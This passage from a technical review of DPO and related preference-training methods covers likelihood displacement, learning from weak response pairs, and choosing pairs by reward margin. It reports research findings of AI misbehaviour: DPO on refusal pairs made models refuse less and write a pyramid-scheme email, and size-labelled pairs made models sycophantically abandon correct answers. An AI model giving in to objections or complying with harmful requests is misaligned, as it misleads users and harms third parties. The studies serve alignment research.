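To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by it, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group with DPO. Chosen responses became more likely in low-scoring groups and less likely in high-scoring ones, and the change in likelihood followed the order of the scores without exception. When they grouped the pairs by edit distance instead, they found no such pattern, and chosen responses became more likely in almost all groups.

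Length may account for part of this success. The hidden embeddings of two responses nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected response raises the score and a long chosen response lowers it. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one is a 16-token stub, so the two also differ greatly in quality. In one of the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen guide to braiding hair has 268 tokens and the rejected one has 564.

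Razin and colleagues therefore also defined a length-normalised score, which divides the first term by $|y_w||y_l|$ and the second by $|y_w|^2$. They used this score to filter data but used the original score in the ranking test.

### Training a model to refuse

The most serious case of displacement came from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had each model answer every prompt twice. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

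The models refused less afterwards. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

Both models already refused most of these prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's chosen response was a refusal to write an email encouraging women to join such a scheme, and its rejected response was a refusal to help with one. After training, Llama wrote the email. DPO had lowered the likelihood of refusals in general and shifted probability to compliant responses. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, also reduced refusals.

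Razin and colleagues tried several remedies. One added an SFT term, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely. Another kept only the 5% of pairs (about 18 of roughly 370) with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. They also trained on pairs from other models, each with one refusal and one non-refusal labelled by people. The table shows the average change in the chosen response's log-likelihood.

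| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still became less likely. The chosen response's likelihood is therefore a poor measure of whether training worked. Most of the pairs kept after filtering paired a refusal with a harmful answer, so the probability that both responses lost presumably went to other refusals.

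A developer with labels like these could simply discard pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, since those pairs tended to score highest. The score would be more useful where no such labels exist. It also required heavy filtering here, because keeping more than 15% of the pairs made refusals fall again.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement always causes this much trouble. DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, where displacement may often be benign because a prompt has many good answers. But they argue that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct.

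### Changing the two pushes

Most remedies keep the pairs and change how strongly the loss pushes each response. Suppose a loss multiplies the chosen gradient by $d_w$ and the rejected gradient by $d_l$. When the gradients have a positive inner product, Yuan and colleagues' conditions for the chosen response to rise and the rejected one to fall combine into

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l \rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l \rangle}$$

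With norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.9, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is outside this range. At a cosine of 0.99, the range shrinks to between 1.98 and 2.02, so when the responses are nearly identical, a loss with fixed weights will almost always have a ratio outside the range.

Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its norm. This sets the ratio to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is always in the range and equals 2 in the example. The chosen response then rises by 0.1 and the rejected one falls by 0.2. The difference between them grows by only 0.3, compared with 1.4 under DPO, so training would need larger steps.

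Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response falls below its starting likelihood. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, with $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)\big)$$

In the earlier example, the chosen response lost 2 units of log-likelihood, the rejected one lost 10, and the DPO loss fell to 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the DPO-Positive loss rises to 0.80 instead.

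While the penalty applies, however, the ratio of the weights is $(\beta + \lambda)/\beta = 6$, far above the range in the example. The chosen response would rise by 4.2 and the rejected one by 6.8, because entanglement means that raising the chosen response also raises the rejected one. The penalty stops once the chosen response is back at its starting likelihood.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPO-Positive still has DPO's basic weakness, because lowering the rejected response's probability can be enough to bring the loss close to zero. If the chosen response stays at −2 while the rejected one falls to −50, the DPO-Positive loss drops to 0.02. The penalty raises the loss when the chosen response's probability falls, but a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can offset that increase.

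An SFT term adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the DPO loss, so it increases only $d_w$. In the example, at the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, a coefficient between 0.04 and 0.06 would make the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely. A larger coefficient would make both more likely. Razin and colleagues got the most refusals with coefficients of 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma, but the right value depends on the gradients, which differ from pair to pair and change during training.

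Some newer methods control the two pushes separately. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) analyses the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ as "incentive coefficients" and proposes a reward calibration that developers can add to existing losses. The calibration is meant to suppress the rejected response while preserving the chosen one.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the gradient from a rejected response that is already very unlikely, so the model keeps learning from the chosen response for longer. Under standard DPO, making the rejected response even less likely widens the margin until the DPO weight approaches zero, and the model then stops learning from both responses.

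Other proposals depart further from DPO. DPO derives its loss from a measure of how far the model drifts from the reference model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes that measure. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes searching for small parameter changes that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of following the gradient of the difference between the two.

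### Weighting the tokens

Since shared tokens cause much of the entanglement, a loss could also give them less weight. Yuan and colleagues sketch a version of DPO that learns which tokens matter and leaves out the rest. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler rule that leaves out frequent tokens. This lowered the average cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at every checkpoint measured, although the paper doesn't claim that masking solves the problem in general.

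*GAW-PO* (2026) compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the paired chosen response and with the average over all chosen responses. It protects tokens whose gradients align with either, because making them less likely would also make text that the model should keep less likely. A variant that sorts the chosen gradients into four clusters instead of averaging them all scored 47.94, compared with 47.82 for the original, a difference too small to show that clustering helps.

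The experiments by Jiang and colleagues indirectly test whether similarity makes revised pairs less effective. Their modified loss gives more weight to the tokens that differ, so it should help revised pairs most if shared text is the main obstacle. It raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.8 points with revised pairs and 1.7 with the original ones, which suggests that shared text was not a special problem for those revisions.

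### Does this count against revised pairs?

Razin and colleagues recommend choosing pairs with "sufficiently distinct preferences", while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend minimal contrast. These recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because the refusal experiment tested a different kind of pair. Two refusals of the same request may have no relevant difference, but DPO still widens the margin between them, so it amplifies whatever differences exist. A good revision differs from the original in a relevant way because it corrects something, and a refusal differs in a relevant way from a harmful answer even if they share many words.

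Similar wording also doesn't reliably indicate similar hidden embeddings. The two refusals about the pyramid scheme both decline the request, but in different words. The Jaccard similarities and edit distances of the CLAIR pairs therefore don't show whether those pairs would have high CHES scores.

The experiments with one changed word don't carry over directly to revised answers either. CLAIR's revisions are fairly extensive, so they contain many contrasting tokens, which makes the chosen response less likely to lose likelihood. But long stretches of copied text may still follow each edit, and Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts a loss under those conditions.

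The Llama-3 results also show that similarity doesn't fully explain DPO's trouble with revised pairs. In June, DPO did much better on the judged on-policy pairs than on the revised pairs, though their responses were nearly as similar on the surface. It did worst on the pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers, which were much less similar to Llama's. The quality of the revisions probably matters too, because lowering the likelihood of better answers would harm Llama more.

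Neither Razin and colleagues nor D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the two recommendations against each other. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES score improves general instruction following. A test could split a set of revised pairs into halves with high and low length-normalised CHES scores, match the halves for quality gap, and train separate models on each half with DPO and APO-zero. If similarity is the problem, DPO should do clearly worse when trained on the high-scoring half. If APO-zero did equally well with either half, developers could keep using pairs that differ only slightly and change only the loss.

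## Learning from two weak responses

A model that imitates responses worse than its own usually gets worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the same responses can still improve the model if it is trained to prefer them over even worse ones. They call the quality gap between the two responses the "delta".

Their hypothesis is that some natural preference pairs meet two conditions:

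1. The chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, so SFT on it does harm or at best nothing.
2. Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

The claim is only that such pairs exist. It can be true even if some datasets fail, so success on one dataset doesn't show that a quality gap is always enough.

The idea came from a pilot experiment on UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues removed every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, then trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. DPO's gains were small, but its training pairs included the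 same chosen responses that made both models much worse under SFT.

### Two controlled tests

In the pilot, some of the chosen responses may still have been better than the Llama models' own. For a cleaner test, Geng and colleagues used a kind of quality they could count, the number of bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 such headings per response.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections after training |
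|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with 3 sections made it write fewer sections. Training it with DPO to prefer 3 sections to 2 made it write far more, although every response in the data had fewer sections than the model already wrote. The controls rule out DPO training in general as the cause. When the labels were reversed, the model almost stopped using headings, and when both responses had the same number of sections, it hardly changed.

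The trained model also overshot, turning nearly every word into a heading, which no user would want. It had learned from DPO to use more headings, but not how many are enough.

The simplified linear model of DPO described earlier may explain why the jump was so large. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 0.8 requires the chosen response to gain 8 in log-likelihood relative to the rejected one. If the responses differ by a single heading, that heading must account for the whole 8, and each further heading then makes a response about 3,000 times more likely than it would have been. With 9 headings against 2, the same margin needs only 8/7 per heading, a factor of about 3. Training on pairs that differ slightly in one feature can therefore increase the model's use of that feature more than training on pairs that differ widely in it.

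The second test compared responses on general quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, always picking the most likely next token. They then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's, so no chosen response was better than what it could already produce.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of 8 benchmarks |
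|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the sibling's | 64.3 |
| DPO, sibling's answers over its own | 63.2 |

A gain of 0.4 points could be chance, but the reversed control makes a real effect more plausible. Flipping the labels changed the average by 1.1 points, and with the correct labels, scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where the score fell from 72.7 to 71.4. Still, a model seems to gain little from training to prefer its own responses to those of a weaker sibling.

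### Matching the Tülu 3 data with small models

The full-scale test started from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published their training data. To build the preference data for the 8B version, they collected 271,000 prompts and had a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer them. GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the best answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

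Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the response pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The labels were based on model size, so no judge compared the responses. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The chosen responses were worse than those in the original data, with an average GPT-4o score of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44.

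| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected responses) | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen responses) | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 |
| After DPO on the original data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 |

The model trained on the cheap data did as well as the one trained on the expensive data. The 0.4-point lead in average score comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on Qwen pairs scored 36.1 and the other scored 32.8. Without that benchmark, both models average 66.1.

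However, Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, was about as good on average as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model in training, and twice as good on the competition problems in MATH, so the gain there could be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and IFEval (instruction following) are better evidence that a model can learn from weak responses. On IFEval, Qwen scored 7 points below Tülu, yet Tülu improved by 7 points after training on the pairs.

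Pairs from weaker models also worked, but less well. Using Qwen 2.5 1.5B for the chosen responses and the 0.5B model for the rejected ones raised the average to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself scored 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Using Llama 3.2 3B for the chosen responses and the 1B model for the rejected ones raised it to 61.1. The method also worked with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own developers' preference data.

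When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same Qwen pairs, it agreed with the labels based on model size 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size labels.

Agreement with GPT-4o doesn't prove that a label is right, since AI judges have biases. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead checked size labels against known answers. It used seven pairs of models, three on grade-school mathematics and four on questions that require several searches. In about four fifths of the response pairs, both responses were right or both were wrong, so the check could test the labels only on the remaining fifth. Among those, the larger model was right 84% to 89% of the time on the search questions but only about 66% of the time on mathematics. Training still helped in both settings, so the data can be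 useful even when about a third of these labels are wrong.

### How wide the gap has to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, which make 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, with the larger model's response as the chosen one, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all of them. They measured the gap between the models in a pair by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5.

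The trained model's average score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. The weak-response data and the Tülu 3 data both had gaps above 0.55, which would explain why they performed equally well.

The gap alone doesn't explain two of the results. Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B helped less than expected from their gap, probably because that model is so much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. And of the 21 datasets, the only ones that made the student worse were those that paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model, even though they contained some of the best responses.

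During training on the harmful datasets, both responses became less likely, which is the pattern that gradient entanglement produces. Geng and colleagues suspect that this matters most when both responses are far better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. But pairing the 32B model with the 14B one did no harm, so training on strong responses of similar quality isn't always harmful. Geng and colleagues leave open how much depends on the choice of objective. APO-zero, which makes the chosen response more likely, would be a natural test of their explanation.

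On the same datasets, imitating responses through SFT helped only when they came from models stronger than the student, and it helped more when those models were stronger. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, improving them added little to DPO, although Pan and colleagues argue that their quality is what limits it. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from GPT-4o and human writers, so further SFT had less to add.

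### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, one that sorts points into two classes. Each point $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its class depends on which side of a plane it lies. An arrow $\theta^*$ of length 1, perpendicular to the plane, represents the true rule. The student and two teachers are arrows too. The accuracy of each depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle with $\theta^*$:

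$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

Both teachers label every point. The better teacher's label is the chosen response and the worse teacher's is the rejected one. Where the teachers agree, the push up and the push down cancel, so the student learns nothing from that point. Where they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all points, each step moves the student along

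$$v = \frac{\theta_w}{\|\theta_w\|} - \frac{\theta_l}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

where $\theta_w$ is the better teacher and $\theta_l$ the worse one. The part of $v$ that points along the true rule is $\alpha_w - \alpha_l$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however poor they both are.

Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 with the true rule and the student has 0.8, so their accuracies are 67%, 60% and 80%. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student down towards 67%, but the difference between the teachers has a component of +0.2 along the true rule.

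The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' mistakes, and these could turn the student the wrong way. The theorem therefore requires that

$$\kappa = (\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, and $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal, which is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 in the example. For a student with a cosine of 0.95 it would be only 0.02, because a better student has less to gain from the same teachers. The second term measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors reinforces the errors the student already makes.

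Whether the useful signal is strong enough depends on the number of dimensions. If the teachers' errors are perpendicular to each other, the condition holds in the example as long as the cosine between $e_0$ and $e_v$ is below about 0.12. Two random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions, so roughly one random pair of teachers in eight would break the condition with 100 dimensions, and almost none would with 2,000. The published guarantee is more conservative. For an 80% accurate student and teachers at 70% and 60%, it ensures that at least 90% of teacher pairs work once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

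If $\kappa$ is positive, the student is guaranteed to improve if training stops in time, but the size of the improvement is not guaranteed. In the example, with all the errors perpendicular to one another, the student's cosine peaks at 0.802. This raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and training for twice as long would undo the gain.

Teachers are much more useful when they make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes cancel in $v$. If the cosines stay at 0.5 and 0.3 but both teachers' errors point in the same direction, still perpendicular to the student's, the student can reach an accuracy of about 88%. The argument for minimal contrast therefore also applies to whole models, which is a reason to take both responses from one model family.

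Real training differs from the theorem's setting in many ways. The theorem covers a linear classifier and a loss with no logistic function to slow learning. Its predicted gain also keeps growing with the gap between the teachers instead of levelling off at 0.55.

### Pairs that failed

All seven pairs of models that Sun and colleagues checked for label accuracy improved their students' average scores. The best mathematics pair, DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B, raised Qwen3-8B from 72.5 to 77.2 on four reasoning benchmarks. An eighth pair failed. It came from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to answer questions by searching, and consisted of the 7B model's responses over the 3B model's. Training on it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several searches, by 1.3 F1 points. (F1 measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct one.)

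ZeroSearch trains its models with another language model that imitates a search engine and makes the task steadily harder. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two ZeroSearch models learned different skills because they trained with different imitations, so the larger model wasn't simply a better version of the smaller. If so, these two models, the teachers in the theorem, would share too few of their mistakes.

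They didn't test this explanation, and the drop may be noise. When they retrained the models for their main method with three random seeds, scores on MuSiQue varied by about 3 points. But they saw a similar failure with another family, trained by a method called SSRL, which makes it a little less likely that the drop was due to chance.

Curci and colleagues report a broader failure with their regenerated versions of the OLMo 2 preference data. The original, judged data raised OLMo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. With data from a single pair of models, the average change was −0.14 points. Six other small models, from 1.5B to 8B, all improved when trained on the original data. When trained on responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three of them got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

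The students' implicit rewards ranked the chosen response first about 27% more often on the single-pair data, but there was no matching gain on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues conclude that the students relied on the generators' styles to tell the responses apart.

This is hard to reconcile with the Tülu 3 result, where a single pair of models did as well as judged data. Part of the explanation may be that Curci and colleagues often used generators far stronger than their students. One pair was Gemma 2 27B over 9B, while some of the students had around 2 billion parameters. This setup resembles the harmful pairing of Qwen's 72B and 32B models. They also didn't try the pair that worked best for Tülu, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. Together, the studies suggest that a single pair can be enough, but that a developer can't assume so without testing.

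Mixing generators helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew the two responses for each prompt from different tiers, still without a judge. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B. Mistral 7B didn't benefit, and all gains remained well below those from judged data.

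Sun and colleagues also combined pairs by training a separate LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, on the data from each pair and then merging the adapters. With three pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 79.3 on the reasoning benchmarks. When trained on a mixture of the same data, it scored only 74.9, less than the 77.2 from the best single pair.

### Olmo 3 and other recipes

The most prominent use of the method so far is in Olmo 3, a family of fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its developers were training the models to reason at length before answering, and had already done extensive SFT on such reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The developers therefore used Qwen's responses as the chosen ones and paired them with the worst responses they could get.

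| Benchmark | 7B, before DPO | 7B, after DPO | 32B, before DPO | 32B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

Responses that no longer helped as examples to imitate brought clear gains in mathematics and programming when used in preference pairs. IFEval scores fell by more than the usual variation between evaluation runs, which the developers put at 0.9 points, and scores on a second test of instruction following fell too. For Tülu, the same kind of data had raised IFEval by 7 points. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, brought the scores back up to 88 and 89. That stage also worked better after DPO than directly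 after SFT.

These figures compare models before and after DPO, so they don't show whether judged pairs would have done better. The developers of Olmo 3's ordinary chat model used both kinds of pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the 7B model's data as 125,000 pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. According to Curci and colleagues, the developers found that the two labelling methods complement each other.

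The chosen responses in Olmo 3's and SmolLM3's size-labelled pairs come from Qwen3-32B, which is far stronger than a 3B or 7B student. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a closer replication and also measures the quality gap in each pair. Training Nemotron-8B with DPO to prefer a 7B model's reasoning over a 3B model's improved it, while SFT on the 7B model's reasoning made it worse.

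### Unwanted differences between the generators

Large and small models differ in more than quality. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then replied with objections such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. Olmo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

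The pairs labelled by size caused most of the increase. Training on them alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Almost nothing in the data looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and in just 11 of them does the user correct a fact. Chosen responses don't agree with users more often than rejected ones do. But Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the DPO loss can pass this on without an explicit example. If one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

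$$\log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. A student that learns this reward becomes more like $C$ and less like $R$ in every respect, whether or not anyone wanted the change.

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. The log ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The effect also appeared in Tülu 3. DPO on the original judged data slightly reduced the model's sycophancy rate, but DPO on responses rewritten by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B more than doubled it.

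Six other preference objectives, including APO-zero and APO-down, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses increased it less than half as much. Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference, and a random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect.

Blank and colleagues recommend generators with similar rates of sycophancy, or a judge that chooses from a large pool of models. The first option restricts which models a developer can pair. In the model families Blank and colleagues tested, larger and more capable models were often more sycophantic, so choosing a larger model to widen the quality gap will often widen the sycophancy gap too.

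## Choosing pairs by the size of the gap

The quality gap between two generators is an average, so when Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answer the same prompt, the larger model's answer may be much better, slightly better or worse. A developer who can score individual responses can choose which pairs to keep, usually by the difference between the two scores.

### Noisy labels and idle pairs

The argument for wide gaps is that they reduce label noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labelled order is right about 55% of the time when the rewards of two responses differ by 0.2, and about 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Among 100 pairs with the narrow gap, about 55 train the model in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one, a net of 10. The net for the wide gap is 76, so a developer would need almost eight times as many narrow pairs to match it. When a reward model assigns the labels,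 they always match its scores, but a small scoring error is more likely to reverse a narrow gap than a wide one.

However, the DPO weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. A pair that the model already separates by a large margin therefore takes as much computation as any other but barely changes the model.

These two arguments concern different margins. With $r_\phi$ for a separate reward model and $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, they are

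$$m_{\text{ext}} = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l), \qquad m_{\text{imp}} = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The external margin estimates how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, while the implicit margin measures how far the model has already learned the preference. Four hypothetical pairs show how selection rules based on the two margins can disagree.

| Pair | External margin | Chance that the label is right | Implicit margin | DPO weight |
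|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 88% | 4 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 55% | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.2 | 55% | −2 | 0.88 |

Choosing the pairs with the widest external margins ranks A and B equally, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from B. If we choose the smallest implicit margins instead, D comes first, even though its label is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Only A has both a wide external margin and a narrow implicit one, so requiring both selects A alone. Subtracting the implicit margin from the external one wouldn't work as well, because it would rank D, at 2.2, above A, at 2.

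Selecting pairs by implicit margin also requires an extra training run, because all implicit margins are zero before training. A developer must first train a model on some preference data, then use its margins to choose pairs for the main run.

### How wide a gap works best

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, set a minimum external margin. They had a Llama-2-7B model write 16 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and considered all 120 possible pairs. They kept a pair if

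$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, the threshold $\eta$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response would win. Thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 therefore require score gaps of at least 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2.

The table shows results for 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model on 300 questions. They don't include the correction for length that AlpacaEval added later.

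| Training pairs | Number of pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Original labelled responses | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3 |
| Best over a random response | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| Best over worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| Threshold 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| Threshold 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| Threshold 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

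The best threshold differs between the two benchmarks and also across the other runs. On questions from the WebGPT dataset, the same reward model gave its worst results at a threshold of 0.80, with 5.20 on MT-Bench and 67.6% on AlpacaEval. A weaker reward model gave its best results at that threshold, with 5.31 and 72.9%.

Some of the variation in scores between thresholds is noise. A threshold of 0.85 with $\tau = 0.8$ requires almost exactly the same gap as 0.80 with $\tau = 1$. Khaki and colleagues ran both, on 63,796 and 63,938 pairs that must have been nearly identical, and the AlpacaEval scores were 77.3% and 79.7%, so a two-point difference between thresholds means little.

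Lowering the threshold also adds pairs, so the table can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the amount of data. When Khaki and colleagues cut their datasets to the size of the others, their method still did better on MT-Bench. But a threshold also changes which prompts the model is trained on, because prompts whose responses all score alike contribute no pairs. In the strictest WebGPT run, 12,193 prompts yielded 3,449 pairs, so at least 8,700 prompts dropped out.

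Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, kept every prompt and varied which responses they paired, based on where the rewards fell in that prompt's distribution. They started from four models, two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. For each prompt, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards ($\sigma$ here is not the logistic function). They then picked the responses with rewards nearest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, along with those with the highest and lowest rewards. These seven positions give 21 kinds of pair, and they trained each model on each kind separately, for a total of 84 runs.

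Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6%, although no kind of pair made a model worse than it was before DPO.

The best-over-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is probably bad in some obvious way, such as breaking off early. A model can quickly learn to tell such a response from a good one, and the weight DPO gives the pair then falls before the model has learned anything subtler.

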